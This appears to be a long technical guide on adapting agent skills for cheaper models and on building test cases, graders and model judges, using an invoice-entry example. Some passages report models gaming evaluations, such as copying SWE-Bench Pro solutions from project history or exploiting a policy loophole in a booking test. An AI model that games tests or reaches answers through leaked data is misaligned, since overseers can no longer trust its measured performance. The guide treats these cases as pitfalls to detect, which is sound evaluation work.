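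| Cheaper model | Test | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill | Strong model, original skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OfficeQA | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | DABench | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OfficeQA | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 | 57.1 |
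| GPT-5.4-mini | DABench | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | SpreadsheetBench | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | DABench | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 74.0 |

Using the original skill gave worse results than using no skill in six of the eight settings. A developer who saw poor results after copying a skill from the strong model to the cheaper one might wrongly conclude that the cheaper model could not do the job. After the repairs, every cheaper model did better than it had with the original skill or with no skill. GPT-5.4-mini matched GPT-5.4 on data analysis, but it remained 16 points behind on spreadsheets and 27 points behind on the Treasury questions.

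Comparing against the strong model's traces helped the weaker of the two GPT mini models more. Lan and colleagues also ran EvoSkill, a method that repairs a skill using the cheaper model's own failures. On spreadsheets, GPT-4.1-mini reached 36.5% with EvoSkill and 48.5% with their method. For GPT-5.4-mini, the two methods differed by 1.5 points on spreadsheets, 2.9 on the Treasury questions and not at all on data analysis. If the wholesaler's cheaper model is fairly capable, a developer may get most of the benefit by reading only its failed traces and correcting the skill.

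The repairs also made the skill more specific. Anthropic's original spreadsheet skill required models to always use formulas. The version for GPT-5.4-mini calls for formulas if the workbook should update and allows fixed values if the user requests them. It also has a single step of several hundred words, with rules for merged cells, date series and category codes. Some of these rules look like answers to particular training tasks. Still, the repaired skills helped on a related test of questions about tables, which was not used in the repairs. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 44.4% to 69.2%, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 75.6% to 77.6%.

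The extra text costs little with a very cheap model. At Haiku 5.5's price, reading another thousand tokens costs $0.0001 each time. Extra steps can cost more, because the model may reread the whole history of the run at every step. The developer should therefore measure the cost per invoice again after repairing the skill.

### Testing the strong model again

The repaired skills also helped GPT-5.4, although Lan and colleagues had not adapted them for it. Its spreadsheet pass rate rose from 67.5% to 76.5% with the skill repaired for GPT-4.1-mini, and to 81.3% with the one for GPT-5.4-mini. They argue that a strong model sometimes skips the same steps, so writing them down makes it more consistent.

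When both models use the repaired skill, GPT-5.4-mini is 29.8 points behind GPT-5.4 on spreadsheets, slightly more than the 28 points with the original skill. The gap shrinks to 16 points only if GPT-5.4 keeps the original skill. GPT-4.1-mini did catch up somewhat, from 42 points behind to 28. On data analysis, the tie at 86.0% is with GPT-5.4 on the original skill, and GPT-5.4 might have improved with the repaired one too.

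Suppose the wholesaler's strong model enters 97% of invoices correctly with the original skill and the cheaper model enters 93.5% correctly with the repaired one. The loss of 3.5 points is below the break-even loss of 4.8 points. If the repaired skill raises the strong model's accuracy to 98.5%, the loss becomes 5 points and switching is no longer worthwhile. The company can use the old baseline to check whether quality would fall below today's level. To decide whether to switch, it has to compare the models using the best skill it has for each, since it could keep the strong model and give it the repaired skill.

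Claims that a small model with a skill can match a larger one often rely on an unequal comparison, in which only the small model has the skill. In Li and colleagues' results, MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of tasks with skills, while the stronger GLM 5.1 passed 32.7% without them and 58.4% with them. A company that has already paid for a skill can give it to either model.

### Moving a skill from one model to another

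According to Hugging Face's post, "Skills that work on weaker models will definitely work on stronger ones." If this were true, the wholesaler could repair the skill for the cheaper model and safely use it on the strong model too. The strong model also needs a working skill because it handles the escalated invoices, which are often the most difficult.

GPT-5.4's gains from the repaired spreadsheet skills support the claim, but other results contradict it. In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had models build up skills over repeated attempts and then gave the skills to other models. A spreadsheet skill developed by Qwen-3.5-4B raised that model's own score from 14.6% to 21.1%. The same skill lowered the scores of two Google models, the much stronger Gemini-3.5-Flash from 50.5% to 18.1% and Gemma-4-31B from 48.3% to 37.1%.

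The skill contained workarounds for the small model's weaknesses, such as restricting Python commands to a single line. These helped Qwen avoid errors but prevented Gemini from writing a complete script. The skill also split the checking into many small operations, so Gemini could run out of steps before it finished. Huang and colleagues found a milder case in which the spreadsheet skill from Qwen3.5-9B's traces raised Qwen's score by 3.2 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 2.0.

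The result depends heavily on what the skill contains. On a set of mathematics questions, a skill from Qwen-3.5-4B raised Gemini-3.5-Flash's score from 33.0% to 67.5%. Gemma-4-31B scored 73.1% with the same skill, compared with 56.7% with its own. Tang and colleagues conclude that general procedures transfer well between models, while workarounds for one model can harm another. Lan and colleagues' repairs mostly made good practice explicit, which may be why they helped in both directions.

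Skills from strong models usually help weaker ones. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) reports that success rates did not fall when six models used a library of skills that GPT-4o had produced. With the library, Qwen3.5-9B completed 98.5% of household tasks in a simulation, slightly more than GPT-4o. Yan and colleagues also report that their skills worked on other models without adaptation. In *SkillGen*, however, 30% of 120 skill transfers between models lowered the score, while 42% raised it by more than five points. The six losses in Lan and colleagues' tests came from skills that Anthropic and outside developers had published and that had already helped a strong model.

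The wholesaler should therefore test the skill separately on each model that will use it. If the repairs make the strong model perform worse, it can keep two versions with the same accounting rules and different working instructions. Somebody then has to update both when a tax rate changes. Keeping the rules in a shared reference file makes it harder to forget one.

### Missing instructions and missing ability

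Better instructions help only if the model can carry them out. *Work2Skill* gave Qwen3.5-9B the skills that GPT-5.5 had written from recordings of people at work. Qwen's average score rose from 24.3 to 36.7 out of 100. GPT-5.5's rose from 74.7 to 85.3 with the same skills, so the gap between the models narrowed only from 50 points to 49.

The weakest models may gain the least from skills. In SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the lowest score without skills and the smallest improvement, from 16.0% to 20.1%. Tang and colleagues gave one spreadsheet skill to three Qwen models of increasing size, which gained 18.4, 26.2 and 40.9 points. On long documents, Qwen-3.5-4B wrote a search procedure that raised a larger Qwen model's score from 42.1% to 52.9%. The same procedure lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5%, because it tended to lose track of the instructions and go back to its usual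 way of reading.

A skill can also lead a model to use methods that are too difficult for it. Huang and colleagues saw this with Qwen3.5-9B on spreadsheet tasks. Without a skill, the model usually read the data into a simple table and wrote the whole file back, which could damage the layout. With some skills, it edited the workbook in place, which preserved more of the layout but required more complicated code, and the model made more mistakes.

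Lan and colleagues conclude that their method can largely repair failures of procedure but has difficulty with failures of ability. A developer needs to know which kind remain, and can start by reading the trace of a failed invoice. If the cheaper model never compared the bank account, the skill may lack a clear instruction. If it made the comparison but misread a digit on the scan, repeating the instruction is unlikely to help.

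When a case is harder to classify, the developer can rerun the invoice and supply the strong model's result for one step, such as the correct text of the scan. If the cheaper model then writes the right entry, its problem was reading the scan. If it still chooses the wrong expense code, the developer can state the relevant rule in the request. If that works, it suggests that the skill omitted the rule, buried it or put it in a file the model did not open. Each variation needs several runs because a model may get a difficult invoice right by luck.

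The company can sometimes still use the cheaper model when it lacks an ability the task requires. A script can do the arithmetic and comparisons, and a better scanner may solve the reading problem. If the model fails to follow a long skill, the company can split the work into two shorter tasks, each with its own instructions. If only certain invoices cause trouble, such as handwritten ones, the harness can send those to the strong model. If none of these fixes work, the company can try fine-tuning or a different model.

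The developer should limit the number of repair rounds in advance. Lan and colleagues stop after six rounds, or sooner if the skill stops changing. If the same invoices still fail after two or three different kinds of instruction, more editing will probably add special cases for the training invoices without making the model better at reading new ones.

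## Building the test cases

Testing whether the skill works on new invoices requires invoices that were not used to repair it. Each test invoice needs an expected answer. If that answer is wrong, a correct entry will fail and a wrong one may pass.

### Where the cases come from

The wholesaler can start with a random sample of last year's invoices. It will contain the usual suppliers in about the usual proportions, along with stamps, folds and handwritten notes that nobody would think to invent. But it will contain few rare documents. If one document in 200 is a credit note, a sample of 100 will probably include none.

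Past failures supply some of the missing cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures in the bug tracker and support queue. The wholesaler could look through corrections in its ledger and complaints from suppliers. Kundel and Chua also treat every manual fix a developer makes while trying out a skill as a possible test. They find 10 to 20 prompts enough to catch early faults in one skill, though comparing two models whose scores differ by a few points takes many more.

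For the remaining gaps, the developer can make synthetic cases. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, recommend naming the dimensions along which inputs vary and combining one value from each. For invoices, these might be:

```
document:      PDF / clean scan / poor scan
type:          invoice / credit note
bank account:  same as in the list / different / missing
currency:      euro / dollar
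```

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations, including some that the company may never have received, such as a badly scanned credit note in dollars with a new account number. Asking a model to "write 36 varied invoices" would probably produce many similar ones. The developer should read real traces before choosing the dimensions. Husain and Shankar often see teams automate their evals before looking at their data.

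Invoices that a model invents also tend to be tidier than real ones, so editing a copy of a real invoice is often better. If the developer changes only the account number, the rest of the page stays realistic, and the developer knows in advance that the right answer is to put the entry on hold.

Some cases should test whether the model refrains from acting when no action is needed. The wholesaler's skill excludes quotations, reminders and statements, so the eval needs a few of each. Schmid warns in *Practical Guide to Evaluating and Testing Agent Skills* that a skill with too broad a description could trigger on every request. The eval also needs invoices that shouldn't be put on hold. If every test invoice had a changed bank account, a model that put every invoice on hold would get a perfect score.

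The test set needs more high-stakes inputs than their share of the real work. Changed bank accounts may appear on only one invoice in a hundred, but they are the main reason the wholesaler has a separate limit on severe failures. The developer can include as many of these cases as needed, as long as they keep the results for each kind of input separate.

### Three sets of cases

The developer should divide the cases into three sets before the strong model writes anything. The strong model uses the first set to write and repair the skill. The second set is for choosing among versions of the skill and among cheaper models. The third, the final test set, is for the deciding comparison.

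*SkillGen*, whose system writes skills automatically, gives a detailed method for the second set. The system studies traces from 70% of the cases available for building a skill and keeps the other 30% for verification. For each version of the skill, it compares the same model's results on the verification cases with and without the skill. A case that changes from fail to pass is a repair, and one that changes from pass to fail is a regression. After up to eight rounds, the system picks the version with the highest number of repairs minus regressions. It uses that version only if the difference is at least two cases and at least 5% of the verification set.

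Counting regressions is essential because a skill that fixed ten invoices and broke nine others would look like a great success if a developer reran only the invoices that had failed.

On new cases, SkillGen's skills raised the score in 50 of 80 combinations of model and test, left it unchanged in 25 and lowered it in five. The verification step rejected one skill that would have cut Qwen-2.5-7B's score on programming problems from 25.3% to 16.0%. But it accepted a chemistry skill that cut Mistral-Nemo's score from 43.3% to 20.0%; the skill corrected three answers and broke ten that had been right. SkillGen had only 30 cases for building that skill, so about nine were available for verification.

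Even a large verification set cannot replace the final test set. SkillGen chooses the version with the highest verification score, so that score is probably partly due to luck. The skill writer also receives feedback on what went wrong in the verification cases, so later versions can be tailored to them.

When the final test turns up failures, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, allows evaluators to fix spurious ones but not real ones, which they should have worked on with the development cases. If the wholesaler's file server crashes during the test, the developer can rerun the affected invoices for both models, but if the cheaper model misreads a credit note, the failure counts. If the developer then repairs the skill, they have used that credit note for training and need new cases for the next final test.

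Dividing the cases at random can leave near copies in different sets. A landlord's monthly invoice may change only in its date and number, so all twelve invoices from a year should go into the same set. The wholesaler should also reserve some suppliers for the final test, to check how well the skill works on unfamiliar layouts. SkillGen's skills for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, raised its score by 2.7 points on familiar types of household tasks but lowered it by 2.4 points on new types.

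### Who supplies the right answers

The quickest way to get 200 expected entries is to run the strong model on 200 invoices and save its output. That output is a useful reference because it records what the company would get if it kept the strong model. But if the model is right 97% of the time, about six of the 200 entries will be wrong.

The old ledger is flawed too, with mistakes that nobody noticed and entries that follow rules the company has since changed. One practical method is to compare the two and have a bookkeeper settle every difference by checking the invoice. Where the two agree, the bookkeeper can check a random sample of the ordinary entries. Every case with a changed bank account should get a full check, because one wrong answer there could hide a severe failure.

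Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If two bookkeepers choose different expense codes for the same delivery charge, the invoice isn't yet a usable test. The company has to settle the rule and add it to the skill, or let the grader accept both codes.

Sometimes a model finds an acceptable answer that nobody expected. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed as written because the model found a policy loophole that gave the customer a better result. The company has to decide whether that should pass, since an airline may not want its agent to look for loopholes.

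### When the skill and the tests share an author

If the strong model wrongly books delivery charges as a transport expense in both the skill and the expected entries, a cheaper model that follows the skill will pass, and one that books the charges correctly will fail. The eval then measures only how closely a model follows the skill, including its mistakes.

The sample tests for upskill show how this can happen. Hugging Face has Claude Opus write both the skill and the test cases, and publishes two of the cases. One asks for a CUDA kernel's configuration file, build.toml, for Nvidia's H100 chip, and checks that the answer contains "9.0", the chip's code number. The other asks for a basic kernel template and checks for "cuda_runtime.h", a standard file that such programs include. An answer that said only "I have left out cuda_runtime.h" could pass the second test. The first test can pass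 a wrong answer or fail a correct one.

| Answer to the request for a build.toml | Test result | Usable file? |
|---|---|---|
| "The H100's code number is 9.0, but I don't know the file format." | Pass | No |
| A file with "9.0" in a section where the format has no such option | Pass | No |
| A complete file with no list of chips, which builds for every supported chip | Fail | Yes |

The sample skill itself contains the mistake from the second row. It lists the chip's number as "capabilities" in the general CUDA section of the file. According to Hugging Face's *Writing Hub kernels with kernel-builder*, that section accepts only a minimum and a maximum version of Nvidia's toolkit. Chip numbers belong in the individual kernel's section, under "cuda-capabilities", and most developers should leave them out. A cheaper model that copies the skill's mistake still passes. An equivalent check for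 the wholesaler would look for "1475.60" anywhere in the entry, so it would accept a total written in the tax field.

Having another model write the tests helps only if it doesn't repeat the skill writer's mistakes, so it should at least work without seeing the skill. In OpenSkill, a system by Yan and colleagues that researches a topic before writing a skill about it, a fresh session of the model writes the tests. That session can see the task and the output files but not the skill writer's conversation or code. It recalculates the expected values from the original inputs or takes them from facts found in a separate search, such as the number of rows in a public dataset.

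They then compared the generated tests with the benchmark's real tests, which people had written and the system had never seen. The table gives the number of tasks.

| | Passed the real tests | Failed the real tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the generated tests | 33 | 25 | 58 |
| Failed the generated tests | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 41 | 43 | 84 |

The generated and real tests agreed on 60.7% of tasks. Of the 41 results that passed the real tests, 33 also passed the generated ones, a recall of 80.5%. But only 56.9% of the results that passed the generated tests also passed the real ones (the precision), compared with 49% of all results. The skill writer had been revising its work to pass the generated tests, which may have made a pass less informative.

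Nevertheless, in a sample of 15 tasks, a model judge found that the generated tests addressed the purpose of 120 of the 135 real tests, or 88.9%. But a test can address a purpose without checking it properly. Of the 25 results that wrongly passed, 11 had a valid structure but incomplete or incorrect content, such as a well-formed file with wrong numbers. Another 12 were mostly right but failed the benchmark because it requires every real test to pass. The other two were entirely wrong, on tasks where the test writer lacked the necessary knowledge.

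Yan and colleagues conclude that the generated tests are good enough to decide on their own when a skill is finished. That may be fine for a draft, but a company that used the results would have accepted 25 failures among 58 passes.

Checking test cases against independent facts would also work well for invoices. A supplier's monthly statement lists what the supplier believes the company owes, and neither the skill nor the strong model helped write it. If the test entries for one supplier don't add up to the statement, somebody should find out why.

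### Tests that reject correct answers

People also write bad tests, even when they are careful. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects that AI companies long used to compare their models. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and the harness then runs tests from the project's original fix. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set appeared in 2024.

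OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem's tests required a function named get_annotation, which the description did not mention, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond what was described. For example, one description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a change that repaired three.

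OpenAI had picked problems that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It still amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500.

Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one showed that it remembered the unstated requirement from the project's release notes. The wholesaler's strong model could have a similar advantage if its habits shaped the expected entries. Suppose it always writes invoice numbers without spaces, the skill doesn't mention this, and the grader requires an exact match. The cheaper model will then fail if it copies a number with the spaces printed on the invoice. Anthropic advises making everything the grader checks clear from the task.

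After the audit, OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation when a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found about 30% of its tasks broken. The Decoder reported that one task's description specified a single space while its hidden test required two. The second audit also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The first was unlikely to find these because it studied only problems that o3 had trouble solving. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents found it in 4.1%. Developers who let a model check their tests should therefore have people check especially for overly lenient ones.

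### Testing the tests

The developer should first run the graders on the bookkeeper's own entries, which must all pass. If one fails, either the entry or the grader is wrong.

The developer then plants errors by copying the correct entries and changing one thing in each: two digits of the total, the sign on a credit note, the supplier, or one character of the bank account. Swapping the net amount and the total catches a grader that only checks whether the right numbers appear somewhere in the entry. The graders must fail all of these entries and count a wrong bank account as severe. If they catch 38 of 40 planted errors, the developer can see from the two they missed what to repair.

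Developers can easily forget to test how the grader handles empty outputs. For the invoice with the unfamiliar account number, the most important test was that the bank_account field must be empty. If the harness crashes and produces nothing, a carelessly written grader may count that field as empty and report a pass, so it must first confirm that an entry exists. The developer should also test the grader on an entry with every field blank and the status "hold", which a model might produce for any difficult invoice without extracting its details.

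The developer then runs the eval without the skill. NVIDIA's tool for evaluating skills does this for every case, with the same model, prompt and grading. Some cases will pass, because a model can read a date or a total without help. But it should not get the wholesaler's expense codes right, and if it does, the answer is probably available somewhere in the harness. The Decoder reports that some models copied solutions to SWE-Bench Pro from the project's history of changes. A model with access to the real ledger could likewise look up the entry a bookkeeper made for the same invoice last year, so the test should use a copy of the ledger from before the invoice arrived.

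A broken skill is another useful control. *Workflows*, the guide to the skill-testing tool agent-exam, recommends confirming that a new test fails on the unrepaired version of the skill. The wholesaler can also put a wrong expense code into a copy of the skill and show that copy to the strong model when it writes new test cases. If the expected entries contain the wrong code, the strong model is copying from the skill, and its other answers need checking against the company's rules.

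Finally, a bookkeeper should review a random sample of cases, including some that both models passed. In OpenAI's second audit, the engineers formed their own judgment from the task, its tests and the reference solution before they read the automated analysis. The bookkeeper should similarly work out each entry before seeing the expected one. If 3 of 30 expected entries are wrong, the full set of 200 may contain about 20 errors, and somebody should check all 200.

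Cases that every model fails are also worth checking. Anthropic says that when a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken. But a developer who checks only the cheaper model's failures, and corrects the expected answer whenever its answer is defensible, can only raise that model's score. The developer should check both models' passes and failures equally carefully. After any correction, the developer should regrade both models' saved outputs, which doesn't require running the models again.

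### Cases that the strong model fails

The strong model cannot supply correct answers for the invoices it gets wrong. Lan and colleagues drop such tasks when they repair a skill, but dropping these invoices from the final test set distorts the comparison because it removes the strong model's errors.

Suppose the strong model is right on 194 of 200 invoices. The cheaper model is right on 185 of those 194 and on three of the other six. On the last three, it makes the same mistakes as the strong model.

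| How the developer scores the models | Strong model | Cheaper model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 cases, with correct answers | 97.0% | 94.0% | 3.0 points |
| Only the 194 cases the strong model solves | 100% | 95.4% | 4.6 points |
| All 200 cases, with the strong model's output as the answer | 100% | 94.0% | 6.0 points |

Dropping the six cases makes both models look more accurate than they are. It also increases the difference between them, because it removes the three invoices on which the cheaper model did better.

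When the strong model's output serves as the answer, the cheaper model's score is still correct, but only because three wrong entries counted as right offset three right entries counted as wrong. The strong model's score rises to 100%, which doubles the difference between the models from 3 points to 6. That exceeds the break-even loss of 4.8 points, so the wholesaler might reject a model that is worth using. If one of the shared mistakes were a wrong bank account, the eval would record no severe failure. A person therefore has to supply the answers for the cases that the strong model fails. For a scan that nobody can read, the right answer is to put the invoice on hold.

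### A suite of 200 invoices

The wholesaler's first suite might look like this:

| Kind of case | Source | Writing the skill | Choosing | Final test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoices | Random sample of last year's | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Poor scans and handwriting | Past invoices that needed correction | 6 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Credit notes, foreign currency, unusual tax | Past invoices and edited copies | 9 | 6 | 15 | 30 |
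| Changed, missing or nearly identical bank accounts | Edited copies and past fraud attempts | 9 | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| Quotations, reminders and statements | Past mail | 6 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | | 60 | 40 | 100 | 200 |

Half of the suite consists of unusual documents, so the plain pass rate will not match the error rate in daily work. Suppose the cheaper model passes 49 of the 50 ordinary invoices in the final test, 8 of the 10 poor scans, 12 of the 15 unusual invoices, and everything else. Its plain score is 94%. If the five kinds make up 88%, 4%, 5%, 1% and 2% of the documents that arrive, the developer multiplies each pass rate by its share and adds the results:

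```
0.88 × 98%  + 0.04 × 80% + 0.05 × 80%
            + 0.01 × 100% + 0.02 × 100%  =  96.4%
```

The cost calculation should use the weighted figure. The developer should fix the weights before seeing any results and score the strong model the same way. The developer should also count the bank account cases separately, because at a weight of 1%, a model could fail all 15 of them and lose only one point.

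A final set of 100 cases is enough to identify a clearly unsuitable cheaper model, but it is probably too small to confirm a difference of three or four points. The wholesaler should therefore keep collecting invoices, with answers a bookkeeper has checked, while the strong model is still doing the work.

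## Grading the outputs

Once the wholesaler trusts its expected entries, it has to decide whether each new entry is good enough. A program can compare most of the fields, but a model judge or a bookkeeper has to read the sentence that explains why an invoice is on hold.

### Programs, model judges and people

| Grader | What it can decide | Running cost for 200 outputs | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
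| Program | Whether a field matches, the amounts add up or a command ran | Almost nothing | Rejects right answers in an unexpected format |
| Model judge | Whether a sentence gives the right reason | About $5 | Passes plausible mistakes, favours certain models and styles |
| Person | Whether an entry follows the company's rules, including in cases nobody foresaw | About $100 | Gets tired, disagrees with other people |

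These costs assume that the judge, at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 for each output, and that a bookkeeper paid $30 an hour spends a minute on each output.

In its documentation on developing tests, Anthropic advises developers to choose the fastest, most reliable and most scalable grader, and ranks programs first. Programs cost less to run than models, and they are also more accurate when a check has an exact answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models to judge whether answers followed simple instructions such as "no commas", which a program can check exactly. The models agreed with the program on 81% to 91% of the instructions. A wholesaler that needs to know whether two account numbers match can avoid such mistakes by comparing them with a line of code.

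People are the usual standard for everything else, but they disagree too. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two researchers compared 400 pairs of open-ended answers and gave the same verdict on 66.5%. Bookkeepers should agree more often about a one-sentence explanation, and the company can check this by having two of them separately grade the same 30 explanations before it asks a model to grade them.

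### How the scoring rule changes the result

A grading program follows its rule exactly, even if the rule is wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) describes a case from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The test software has two rules for extracting the final number from an answer. The strict rule required a bare number after a marker, but the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B often wrote a dollar sign first, as in "$18". The strict rule rejected 617 of 1,000 answers, 336 of which another checker counted as correct. Changing the extraction rule raised the model's reported accuracy from 0.232 to 0.566 on the same answers.

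In a separate run on 200 problems, the strict rule rejected 91 answers (45.5%) that the flexible rule accepted. By comparison, replacing the model with a compressed version changed whether an answer was correct on an average of only 28.7% of problems. Other settings had smaller effects. Moving the worked examples into separate turns of the conversation cut accuracy from 57.5% to 51.5%. These figures come from one small model, and a larger one might follow the expected format more reliably. If so, the extraction rule would penalise the cheaper model more in a substitution test.

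The wholesaler's grader could likewise reject a total written as "€1,475.60" instead of "1475.60". The simplest safeguard is to have the grader read each entry with the code that will import it into the ledger. If that code rejects the total, the failure is real, although one more line of code could fix it for every invoice.

The wholesaler should also score whole entries rather than individual fields, because a bookkeeper has to open and correct an entry whether it has one wrong field or three. Each entry has ten fields. If the strong model gets one field wrong on 3 of 100 invoices and the cheaper model gets one field wrong on 10 of them, the strong model leads by 7 points when scored by entry (97% to 90%), but by only 0.7 points when scored by field (99.7% to 99.0%).

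### Measuring a model judge's errors

A judge makes two kinds of error, failing good outputs and passing bad ones. Its true-positive rate is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its true-negative rate is the share of bad outputs that it fails. To measure these rates, a bookkeeper labels a sample of outputs as good or bad without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the developer then compares the labels with the verdicts.

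Husain and Shankar have published a skill, validate-evaluator, that guides a coding agent through this calibration. It splits the labelled outputs, as with the test cases, so that the developer can use some to improve the judge's instructions and others to measure its error rates. Planted errors can supplement real failures when those are scarce, but they may be easier to spot, so the true-negative rate should come from real failures where possible.

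Suppose the judge passes 95 of 100 good explanations and fails 70 of 100 bad ones. Its rates are 0.95 and 0.70, and it wrongly passes 30% of bad explanations. If one model's true pass rate is 90% and another's is 80%, the judge will report:

```
90% good:  0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885
80% good:  0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.820
```

The better model's score is too low and the other's is too high, so a ten-point gap shrinks to 6.5. Every difference shrinks to 65% of its true size (0.95 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.65). This could lead the wholesaler to the wrong decision. If the cheaper model were really 7 points worse, the judge's scores would show a loss of about 4.6, just below the break-even loss of 4.8.

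Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing the calculation with a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the equation above for the true pass rate:

```
true pass rate = (observed rate + true-negative rate − 1)
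                 / (true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1)

(0.885 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.585 / 0.65 = 0.90
(0.820 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.520 / 0.65 = 0.80
```

The correction removes the bias but increases the uncertainty, because the developer estimates the two rates from a sample and then divides by a number below one. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled outputs and a true pass rate of 90%, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs. If the bookkeeper instead graded 200 randomly chosen outputs and the company ignored the judge, the margin would be about 4 points.

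Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats human grading alone, given the same number of human labels. At a true pass rate of 90%, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must be right about 93% of the time to do so. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

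This limits how far Anthropic's advice to "Prioritize volume over quality" applies. The advice is to prefer many automatically graded cases to a few that people grade, but more cases do not make up for a poor judge when the difference to detect is only a few points. For the final test, the wholesaler could pay a bookkeeper the $100 to read all 200 explanations. The judge is more useful while the developer is repairing the skill, because the same cases may run dozens of times.

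### When the judge errs differently on the two models

The correction also assumes that the developer knows the judge's error rates on each model's outputs. Error rates measured only on the strong model's outputs may be wrong for the cheaper model, though measuring them once would take less work. For example, the cheaper model's wrong explanations might be unusually convincing, so that the judge catches only 40% of them.

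| | Strong model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 90% | 80% |
| Judge's true-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Judge's true-negative rate | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Corrected with the strong model's rates | 90% | 89.2% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 90% | 80% |

With shared rates, a ten-point loss looks like a loss of less than one point, and the cheaper model would probably pass the gate.

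A shared correction can even reverse the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better. But both judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones than they were with Qwen's, and their raw verdicts put Gemma 3 about 12 points behind. The shared correction widened this false deficit to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other, and neither 95% interval came close to the true difference.

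Researchers sometimes have to make this assumption without being able to test it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 had a true-positive rate of 0.871 and a true-negative rate of 0.968. The study used those rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs in which people had written both reviews, and the paper acknowledges that the rates may not carry over to such pairs.

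The wholesaler should therefore have a bookkeeper label explanations from both models, which doubles the labelling. Separate labels may still not be enough if the judge is poor. With separate rates for each model, Fiedler's estimates for biology no longer put the wrong model ahead with confidence, but one interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

A different correction, PPI++, did better. It takes the pass rate that people found in a sample of a model's outputs and adjusts it according to how far the judge's pass rate on all the outputs differs from its pass rate on the sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, so with a very poor judge the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels. In mathematics, PPI++ came within about 1.2 points of the true difference between the two models, which was 0.3 points. In biology, it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but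 by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

Lee and colleagues warn that such corrections become biased if the labelled sample has a different pass rate from the outputs under test. The bookkeeper should therefore label a random sample of each model's final test outputs. If the judge is inaccurate on either model's outputs, people should grade the rest.

### Judges that favour their own outputs

A judge may make different errors on the two models' outputs if it wrote some of those outputs itself. This can easily happen with this procedure, because the strong model is an obvious choice of judge.

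A judge that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, since they may be better. Recent studies account for this by comparing how different judges rate the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did.

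All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol) higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors', but its bias was only 0.97 places because the other judges also thought its answers were the best. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers fewer points than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, so a developer who looked only at scores would have missed its bias.

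Hiding the models' names doesn't remove the bias. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so most of it must come from something in the answers themselves.

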